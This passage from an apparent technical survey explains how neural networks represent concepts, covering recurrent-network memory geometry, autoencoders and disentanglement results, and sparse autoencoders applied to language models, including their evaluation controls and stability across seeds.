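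Whether these networks refute the strong form also depends on the version of the hypothesis. In the two-symbol example, the state is always 0.8 times the first symbol's vector plus 0.2 times the second's. This is a sum of fixed vectors, so the representation is mathematically linear. But it doesn't fit the version in which every feature has its own line, because "A is first" and "A is second" lie on the same line. A researcher who listed the directions in this state would find one for A and one for B, but none for their order.

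Storing symbols by magnitude helps small networks because it requires fewer distinguishable directions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations. Giving each combination its own direction would require 270 directions in a space of 48 or 64 dimensions, while storage by magnitude requires only 30. However, the network can then retrieve the symbols only in order, which suits repetition but few other tasks.

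### Directions that change with age

Time can also use up the space in a hidden state when features are directions. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce each input after a delay of k steps. The network must then hold the latest k + 1 inputs at once. In the simplest version, which has no non-linear functions, the hidden state is

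hₜ = w₀xₜ + w₁xₜ₋₁ + w₂xₜ₋₂ + …

At each step, the network multiplies its old state by the same weight matrix, which turns the direction w₀ into w₁, w₁ into w₂ and so on. An input's direction therefore depends on how many steps ago it arrived. In *temporal superposition*, there are more of these directions than the state has dimensions, so some must overlap.

A ReLU at the output makes the overlap easier to tolerate. Suppose the state has two dimensions, the delay is two steps, and the output is the first entry of the state, or zero if that entry is negative. A new input adds (−1, 0) to the state, and each step rotates it by 90 degrees, first to (0, −1) and then to (1, 0). The output is zero until the input is due, and then it is 1. But if another input arrives just as the first is due, the state is (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0) and the output is zero instead of 1, so the arrangement works well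 only when inputs are rare.

The rotation would also bring the input back four steps later. A network with a linear update can weaken these echoes only by shrinking the state a little at each step. A network with a ReLU in its update can delete an old input by making that input's entries negative, which the ReLU sets to zero at the next step.

Sharma and colleagues also gave networks with a two-dimensional state five features of unequal importance to remember. With no delay, a network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. It kept three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and only the most important one with a delay of three or more. Storing a feature helps only if it lasts until the network must recall it, so the networks either held a feature for the whole delay or dropped it. Shi and colleagues point out that these solutions were selected, and that only about 8% to 54% of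 the trained networks showed these geometries.

Like the toy models of superposition, this study assumes directions from the start, so it can't show whether networks tend to use them. It does show that a direction a probe finds just after an input arrives may fail a few steps later. The line attractor avoids this problem because its direction stays much the same from word to word. The difference probably comes from the task. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed delays led to rotating states and random delays led to steady ones, and a review is like a random delay because it can end after any number of words.

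### Memories on a curved surface

In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) examined a memory task that uses angles instead of symbols. The network receives two angles in sequence, each as a point on a circle, and has to output both in order after a variable delay. After the first angle, the network's possible states at any moment form a closed curve. After the second, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which each point represents one pair of angles.

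To follow the shape of this surface, Pellegrino and Chadwick measured how far the state moves when one angle θ changes slightly:

G = ‖∂h/∂θ‖²

A large G means the state distinguishes nearby angles well, while a G near zero means it hardly distinguishes them. They calculated G at each moment from the network's equations. The torus kept its shape during the delay. It was narrower in the direction of the second angle while the network was recalling the first, and narrower in the direction of the first while the network was recalling the second.

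The same kind of warping helped networks ignore irrelevant information. In another task, the network received two noisy signals and a cue that determined which one mattered. The network's state was about equally sensitive to both signals at first, but much less sensitive to the irrelevant one by the time of the decision.

Pellegrino and Chadwick also proved that the curved surface must have one dimension for each stored angle. As with the curves for years and places, curvature doesn't rule out linear reading. These networks output a weighted sum of their units' activity, so when an angle is due for output, a linear probe must be able to read it, at least as a sine and a cosine.

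### From small networks to large ones

None of these experiments used a modern language model, and their results carry over to such models to different degrees. The sentiment result has the best support. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text in a range of large language models. Intervening on that direction changed the models' behaviour on toy tasks and real film reviews. Most of the models are transformers, so the direction doesn't seem to be specific to LSTMs. This doesn't show that transformers also have a line attractor, because they have no hidden state that accumulates evidence in the same way.

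Researchers have so far found storage by magnitude only in networks with few entries and a very simple task, and the larger GRUs did not need it. In *Geometry of Naturalistic Object Representations in Recurrent Neural Network Models of Working Memory*, Lei and colleagues gave recurrent networks more realistic images to remember. These networks kept track of recent items in subspaces ordered by time, which is closer to the large GRUs' solution.

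Csordás and colleagues argue that a network's size alone does not rule out storing information by magnitude, because a large language model also has far more features to represent than dimensions. They suspect that transformers and state space models could store some information this way, but they did not test this. State space models are more likely to do so, since they are recurrent and must compress all their earlier input into a state of fixed size. The experiments on small GRUs show that a trained network can depend on features that have no direction of their own, but they do not show how common such features are.

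## Autoencoders that compress images and text

An autoencoder is trained only to rebuild its input, so nothing in its training favours the concepts people use. If its code still has a direction for smiling or a region for sports news, the concept must come from the data, the need to compress or assumptions the designer built into the network.

### Digits and news stories in short codes

Autoencoders with many layers were hard to train until 2006, when two researchers at the University of Toronto found a good way to set the starting weights. They trained the network one layer at a time, then adjusted the whole encoder and decoder together. One of their autoencoders compressed 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into two numbers. When they plotted each image as a point and coloured it by its digit, the points formed groups by digit. These groups were clearer than those produced by principal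 components analysis, an older technique that describes each image by its position along the directions of greatest variation.

They did the same with 804,414 news stories, using only how often each of 2,000 common word stems occurred in a story. Stories on the same topic again had neighbouring codes. With codes of ten numbers, a story's nearest neighbours shared its topic more often than with latent semantic analysis, the word-count technique mentioned earlier.

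The network never received the digit or topic labels, so the groups are evidence that compression can separate inputs into human categories. But stories about the same topic share many words, and handwritten sevens share many pixels. The inputs differed mainly by category, so these categories were easy to find.

### Units for faces and cats

Faces in ordinary video are harder, because they appear at any size, angle and position. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. It had a billion weights, and training took three days on 1,000 machines. The network repeated three steps three times: it filtered small patches of the image, pooled neighbouring filters so that small shifts mattered less, and evened out the contrast. Its loss had two parts:

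loss = reconstruction error + 0.1 × total activity of the pooling units

The second part keeps most units inactive for any given image, so this network relied on sparse activity instead of the narrow code that the Toronto networks used.

After training, the researchers tested every unit as a face detector on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. They tried 20 thresholds for each unit and kept the best result. They then did the same for cat faces.

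| Detector | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary autoencoder with three layers | 72.3% | 67.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.8% |

Choosing the best unit on the test images inflates its score, but the untrained network's best unit was chosen the same way and reached only 67.0%. When Le and colleagues removed every frame in which a standard program detected a face and retrained the network, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%. The face unit therefore depended on having faces in the training images, even though the images were unlabelled.

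The famous "cat unit" misclassified one image in four. The ordinary autoencoder did no better than a simple linear filter, so reconstruction alone doesn't explain the result. The pooling and contrast steps also mattered, and they reflect the designers' knowledge that a face is still a face when its position or the lighting changes.

### Codes as clouds

A plain autoencoder may decode the points between two training codes into nonsense, because the decoder has never received those points. The variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids this by turning each code into a cloud. For each latent, the encoder outputs a centre μ and a width σ, and the decoder receives a random point from the cloud,

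z = μ + σε

where ε is a random number from the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss adds a penalty for each latent to the reconstruction error:

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent whose cloud has these values for every image carries no information about the image. The penalty is 0.82 for a cloud with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and 3.81 for a more distant, narrower one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1.

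This pressure makes clouds overlap, so the decoder often receives a point that could have come from either of two images. As Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, mistaking one image for the other adds the least reconstruction error when the two look alike. Training therefore tends to place similar images next to each other, so a small step through the space usually changes the picture only slightly.

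### Adding a smile

In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) used this smoothness to edit faces. They trained a VAE on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, together with a second network that learned to tell real images from generated ones. They used the photographs' labels for 40 attributes, such as eyeglasses, only after training. For each attribute, they computed an *attribute vector* by subtracting the average code of the faces without it from the average code of the faces with it.

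Suppose that the code has two latents, and we have three smiling faces and three others.

| | Codes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | (0.9, 0.8), (0.7, 0.6), (0.8, −0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| Not smiling | (−0.3, 0.6), (−0.2, −0.5), (−0.1, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The smile vector is (0.8, 0.4) − (−0.2, 0.2) = (1, 0.2). If a new, unsmiling face has the code (−0.4, −0.3), adding the vector gives (0.6, −0.1), which the decoder should turn into the same person smiling. Adding half the vector gives (0.1, −0.2), which should produce a fainter smile.

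If the second latent stands for hair length, the edit also makes the hair slightly longer, because the smiling people in this sample happened to have longer hair. Larsen and colleagues found the same problem with real photographs. Their moustache vector also made faces look more male, because nearly everyone with a moustache in the data was a man. They expected similar problems with heavy makeup and lipstick.

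*Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) has examples of adding and removing a smile. Subtracting the smile vector from a smiling woman's code changed only the shape of her mouth. A later version, *Improving Variational Autoencoder with Deep Feature Consistent and Generative Adversarial Training* (2019), averaged the codes of 2,000 smiling and 2,000 unsmiling faces and added the vector in steps of a tenth, which made the smile appear gradually.

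This is evidence about whether the network uses the concept, as well as whether it forms it, because the decoder's only input is the code. Adding almost any vector to the code will change the picture, though, and we can compute a difference of averages for any two sets of photographs. The smile vector matters because it changes the smile and little else across many faces. The evidence for that is mostly a selection of pictures judged by eye.

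### One concept per latent

An attribute vector usually involves many latents, and finding it requires labelled examples. It would be more convenient if each latent represented only one *factor of variation*, such as position, size or colour. Researchers call such a code *disentangled*. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced *β-VAE* to learn such a code without labels. It is a VAE with the penalty multiplied by a number β, usually greater than 1.

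Burgess and colleagues showed the effect on images of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE spread the position over four latents, and at some points a small change in the code made the blob jump. With β = 150, the network used two latents and the blob moved smoothly.

They also proposed a reason why latents should line up with factors. If a latent's values have an overall variance of 1 across the data, its average penalty is −ln σ, so precision is expensive. Suppose the decoder needs the position of an object to within σ = 0.1, because a slightly misplaced object gets most pixels wrong, but needs its size only to within 0.5. With one latent for each factor, the penalty is

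−ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = 2.3 + 0.7 = 3.0

If both latents mix position and size equally, noise in either one blurs the position. Both then need σ = 0.1, and the penalty rises to 4.6. A large β magnifies this difference.

In another experiment, the researchers gave a simplified model the true factors and gradually raised the total penalty they allowed. The model encoded position first, then size, shape and finally rotation, as we would expect if factors differ in how much they help reconstruction. A high β also makes the copies blurrier, because it leaves less room in the code for detail.

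The argument depends on the factors needing different precision. If size also had to be accurate to within 0.1, the penalty would be 4.6 for both separate and mixed latents, so it would give no reason to prefer either.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle it

This tie is an instance of a general problem. Suppose that a face depends on two independent factors, smile s and hair length h, each following the standard Gaussian. Now define two other latents,

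a = (s + h)/√2 and b = (s − h)/√2

| Face | Original code (s, h) | Rotated code (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Smiling | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Long hair | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Smiling, long hair | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

The probability of a pair (s, h) depends only on s² + h², its squared distance from the centre. Since a² + b² = s² + h², the new latents a and b are also independent standard Gaussians, although every change in the smile alters both of them. A second decoder can convert (a, b) back into (s, h) and then apply the first decoder. The two decoders produce each face equally often, so we cannot determine from unlabelled photographs, however many we have, which code is right.

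Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many codes fit the data equally well and mix every factor into every latent. If the latents are uniform, rotation alone would change their distribution, because a rotated square has its corners in different places. But we can convert each latent to a standard Gaussian, rotate the Gaussians without changing their distribution, and convert the results back to uniform.

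The rotated code still has a smile direction, (0.71, 0.71), so an attribute vector would work in it. If we instead rotate each point by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, the overall distribution again stays the same and the code is equally good, but the smile now follows a curve rather than a single direction. Training for reconstruction with a Gaussian penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept has a direction, let alone its own latent.

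The theorem applies when there are no assumptions about the data or the model. Training real networks on real data might still produce the right code, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE-based methods, seven sets of images, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They compared each code with the true factors using six scores.

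On average, the method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was due to the random seed, so a run with bad settings could beat one with good settings by chance. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels didn't reliably identify the good runs. When settings that had worked on one set of images were reused on another, they did at least as well as randomly chosen settings only 59% of the time.

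This undermines many pictures of neatly separated latents in earlier papers. The pictures show that a good code can arise, but if someone needed labels to find the good run among 50, the method as a whole used labels. The scores are also uncertain. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, points out that different measures do not always agree on which codes are disentangled.

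### Pairs of images

One way around the theorem is to train on slightly more information than single images provide. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, developed a theory of when such weak supervision is enough. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) went further in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, using pairs of images that differ in only some factors, such as two nearby video frames, without needing labels for which factors changed.

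The rotated code shows why pairs help. If a person starts to smile between two frames, (s, h) might go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while (a, b) goes from (0, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Only one entry changes in the first code, but both change in the rotated one, so a training procedure that favours changes in few entries can reject the rotated code. The researchers proved that knowing how many factors change is enough, provided that the pairs vary sufficiently in which factors they share.

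In practice, their method estimates this number. It compares the two images' clouds in each latent, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and replaces their clouds with an average. The method reliably learned disentangled codes across more than 15,000 models and five sets of images, including one of photographs of a real robot arm. The researchers could also choose good models without labels for the factors.

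### Which assumptions are enough?

By 2026, there were similar guarantees for other forms of extra information. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists side information about each input, the order of events in time, and sparse mechanisms, where each factor affects only a few others. Causal representation learning builds on these results and also tries to recover how the factors influence one another. Researchers now look for features in language models using sparse codes, which rest on a different assumption.

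These guarantees hold only when their assumptions are met. *CausalVerse* (2025) tested causal methods on realistic simulations, such as a ball rolling down a slope, that did not strictly meet those assumptions. With one method, a group of latents predicted the factors almost perfectly (an average R² of 0.97), but single latents matched single factors poorly (an average correlation of 0.43). The poor match is partly expected, because that method aims to recover only groups of factors, but the benchmark found a "substantial gap" for single factors overall.

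Two papers from 2026 returned to learning without labels or pairs. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes that each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the changes from every other factor. It proves that, under this assumption and some technical conditions, independent factors can be recovered if at most one is Gaussian. The factors may also depend on each other, as altitude and temperature do, if every combination of their values is possible.

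The impossibility theorem only ruled out learning with no assumptions, so this result is better understood as a proposal for which assumption to add than as a challenge to the theorem, which is how the paper presents it. The assumption is also demanding. Smiling and ageing, for example, both deepen the lines around the mouth, so their effects on a photograph may well overlap. Simon and colleagues confirmed the theory on artificial data with up to nine factors, but describe enforcing the condition efficiently on high-dimensional data as an open problem.

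Their work helps explain why β-VAEs sometimes succeed. A β-VAE gives each latent its own independent noise, which pushes the latents towards having perpendicular effects. When the researchers let the noise take more flexible shapes but otherwise trained the model the same way, one disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of simple 3D scenes.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish codes that are the same in every training run from codes that match the true factors, since a network could learn the same mixture of factors every time. They train a plain autoencoder and then apply independent component analysis, which looks for the rotation that makes the latents as independent as possible. The method assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the process that turns them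 into data roughly preserves distances.

On four sets of images, the average share of a latent's information that concerned a single factor, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.39 for the plain autoencoder, 0.59 for β-VAE and 0.65 for the new recipe. On the one set of real photographs, a method related to β-VAE did better than the new recipe. The researchers used labels to choose the settings, so these are best-case results for every method. The measure itself may be unreliable. *Who Guards the Guardians?* found that every common measure of recovery fails in at least one ordinary setting. When factors are correlated, one popular measure can give a false positive as high as 0.97.

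Nelson and colleagues also tested their method on a large autoencoder for microscope images of cells. They wanted to detect whether an experiment had switched off a gene, despite irrelevant differences between batches of images. For the gene MTOR, a classifier using the original codes had an average score of 0.663 on new batches, where 0.5 is chance. The score rose to 0.690 after they rescaled the codes to equal variance in every direction, and to 0.705 after independent component analysis. Randomly rotating the rescaled codes instead gave 0.679, so the choice of axes slightly affected the classifier's performance.

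## Sparse autoencoders and text autoencoders applied to language models

Locatello and colleagues proved for images that a code learned without labels is not unique unless the researcher adds an assumption. For language models, the usual assumption is that only a few features are present at any point in a text. Sparse autoencoders rely on this to split an embedding vector into a short list of directions. A method from 2026 instead uses a passage of ordinary English as the code.

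### From one vector to a few directions

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder gives each latent i the value

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

where h is the embedding vector, eᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of directions dᵢ, scaled by these values, plus a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The full set of directions is the *dictionary*. It usually has many more entries than h has dimensions, to allow for superposition. If every dᵢ has length 1, the training loss is

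loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The second term penalizes activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active.

In this example, the embedding vector has two entries, h = (0.8, 0.5), and the dictionary has four directions, with c = 0. The directions' names are labels that a researcher might add after training.

| Latent | Direction d | Encoder weights e | Constant b | e·h + b | Value z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
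| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.5, 2.5) | −2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bridges | (1, 0) | (1, −1.5) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| San Francisco | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Cooking | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

The copy is 0.75 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.05 × (1, 0) = (0.65, 0.45), and its squared error is 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.025. With λ = 0.1, the penalty adds 0.08, for a loss of 0.105. The latents for bridges and San Francisco could have rebuilt the vector perfectly with values of 0.8 and 0.5, but the penalty, and so the loss, would have been 0.13. Training therefore favours a separate latent for a common combination, even when the dictionary already contains its parts. Whether "Golden Gate Bridge" gets its own latent depends on the penalty, the size of the dictionary and how often the bridge comes up, as well as on the network.

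A popular variant, the Top-K autoencoder, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero instead of using a penalty. With k = 1, only the Golden Gate Bridge latent would stay active in the example.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that a direction alone does not determine which inputs activate a latent. With ReLU, a latent is active throughout a half-space. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the example, this is every vector whose two entries sum to more than 1. With Top-K, the active region also depends on the competing latents and may have several separate pieces. Researchers name a latent based on the inputs that activate it, so the name describes this region rather than the direction.

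### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized language model at the time. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on vectors from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original vectors.

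One latent in the largest dictionary had its highest values almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. To measure how specific the latent was, the researchers had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations from 0 (the text has nothing to do with the bridge) to 3 (the latent cleanly identifies the bridge). The strong activations fitted the label well. Some weaker ones occurred on text about other bridges, San Francisco landmarks and monuments. In the language model, low values may represent related ideas or uncertainty, or the autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly.

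Testing whether the latent responds to *every* mention of the bridge is harder. As a basic check, the researchers gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In each language, this latent had the highest average value of any latent. It was also active for pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on vectors from text. A latent that responded only to the English words "Golden Gate" would not have been active in these cases, though this doesn't settle whether the latent counts as a concept.

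To test whether the model uses the latent, Templeton and colleagues fixed the latent at ten times its highest observed value. The model's answers then described the model itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the direction can produce talk of the bridge in an unrelated context. But ten times the maximum is far outside the normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what the model does with the direction at ordinary strength.

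Two latents that respond to code give more precise evidence, because answers about code can be checked. The first was active on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value for faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error.

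The second code latent was active on functions that add numbers, including one that adds only by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set this latent to five times its maximum. The model's output was 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum.

The researchers chose all these latents because they were easy to interpret, so they also compared 100 random latents from the smallest dictionary with 100 random units of the model. Claude 3 Opus described each latent and unit, then used the description to predict its activity on new text. The predictions were considerably better for the latents. For 82% of the latents tested, no single unit in the earlier layers correlated above 0.3 with the latent, so the dictionary does not simply relabel the model's units.

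### Missing, dead and dense latents

Larger dictionaries have entries for rarer concepts, but a larger share of their latents are dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore has roughly 12 million working latents, about four times as many as the middle one, although it is eight times the size. Templeton and colleagues state that their collection of features is incomplete.

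Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens, which conflicts with the idea that each latent detects a rare feature. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense latents are a side effect of training. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the vectors of the language model Gemma 2 2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared, so the dense latents must come from something in the model's own vectors.

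Many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, probably because a ReLU latent cannot be negative, so the dictionary needs two of them to cover both directions along a line. Some dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others track parts of speech or the first letter of the next word. The model probably needs this information at nearly every token, which would explain why these latents are active so often.

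A few of these pairs seem to change meaning from text to text. The two latents in one pair tracked facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model which topic the continuation matched. For the best pairs, at most about 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when they described the topics with examples from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. A fixed label like "casino" would be wrong for such a direction. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model uses it to mark whichever topic is current, but they can't rule out a very abstract feature with one constant meaning.

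### Networks with random weights

A dictionary of readable latents is good evidence of what a network has learned only if an untrained network doesn't produce one too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained Top-K autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They also trained autoencoders on copies with random weights but the trained word vectors, on copies with random word vectors as well, and on the original models before any training.

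They measured interpretability with a two-step test. First, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation of what activates it. The model then uses that explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The scores of the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. Only a control that gave each token a new random vector at each occurrence scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored clearly lower than the trained ones.

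A random network can score well because it still gives the same token similar vectors each time. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few features, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying by any table of weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but there are still only two, with the same strengths. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a latent for the word "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in small simulations these seemed to preserve or even increase the sparsity. The latents in such a case are real features of the text, but the network did not learn them.

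Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers contain more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so most of their latents responded to one token or a few. The multilingual Golden Gate Bridge latent would be hard to explain as a latent of this kind, since nothing in a random network would make the vectors for the English and Greek names similar.

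Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features, but they accept that some latents from trained models clearly are learned. Critics of the paper have mostly replied informally. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarizes responses by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers, who accepted the results but attributed part of them to the automatic scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, one on a one-layer language model and one on chess, in which trained networks did much better than random ones.

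### Partly random autoencoders

The other way to run a control is to keep the trained network and randomize part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after testing whether autoencoders can recover a known dictionary.

For that first test, they created 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and built each vector as a weighted sum of about 20 of them. To imitate real text, they made some features far more common than others, with frequencies ranging from about one vector in 16 to about one in 300,000. They then trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at once. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

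A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well even when its dictionary is almost entirely wrong. All four designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and Top-K recovered 43%. In every case, these were mainly the most common features. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9% of them, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 with an explained variance of about 0.67.

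This test may be harder than the real problem. Ignoring constant factors, the earlier formula for non-linear recovery, k log(m/k), gives about 100 dimensions for storing 3,200 features with 20 present, which is all the test vectors have. The autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, of which typically 160 were active. For those numbers the formula gives about 980 dimensions, and the model's vectors have 2,304. The near-perfect result for Top-K suggests that crowding is not the whole explanation, but Top-K's advantage over the other designs disappeared on real vectors.

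The language model has no known list of features to compare with, so the researchers instead tried three ways of restricting what the autoencoder could learn:

- Random directions: the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the autoencoder learns.
- Near-random directions: each direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
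- Random encoder: the encoder weights stay random, so only the thresholds for becoming active and the decoder can adapt.

They scored each version on several tests. The probing test picks the latents that best separate texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on them. The editing test copies selected latents from one name to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The table shows average results for one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

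| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Near-random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the paper's headline results, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 against a trained autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from random directions, which did badly on editing, and the editing score from near-random directions, which did worse on probing. The random encoder was well behind on most measures, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

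A "near-random" latent can also move a long way towards a real feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is any direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine with f is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature is almost certainly out of reach of an exact match by any latent, but partial alignment may be enough to pass these tests. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68. Even with the tighter limit, a latent can have a cosine of up to 0.31 with f.

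The tests differ in how much they can reveal. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match any given property by chance, which inflates the probing scores. At layer 19, all versions, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Explained variance was the only measure on which the trained autoencoder was significantly better in every comparison, but the synthetic experiment shows that explained variance does not guarantee the right features.

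These results undermine the standard tests more than they undermine sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues agree, calling their findings a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that new designs should have to clearly beat these baselines. There seems to be no direct published reply yet, and the closest is research on whether different autoencoders find the same features.

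### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, it should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They counted a latent as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

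On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but many latents reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and few were in between. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a number chosen to make up for their lower activity. Automatic explanations of the unstable latents mentioned fragments of words 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones, whose explanations more often mentioned phrases and broader groups of meaning.

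As a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of the space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each autoencoder divided that part up differently. This resembles the rotated smile and hair-length codes, where several sets of axes describe the same plane equally well. In such cases, it would make sense to trust the subspace but not to name its individual latents.

Changes to training can reduce the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from latents that had recurred across runs, which reconstructed the vectors about as well as ordinary dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and its direction to be 1, which made dictionaries from different seeds more similar. But agreement between runs can be misleading. According to the same paper, an earlier design appeared stable because every run started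 from the same values.

Two latents can also point the same way yet be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects instead, using networks for images. Li removed a latent's contribution from the network, separately removed that of its closest counterpart in another autoencoder, and compared the two changes in the output. A pair passed if

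‖second change − first change‖² ≤ 0.25 × ‖first change‖²

A second change in the right direction but only half as large would barely pass. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li matched trained latents with the wrong partners.

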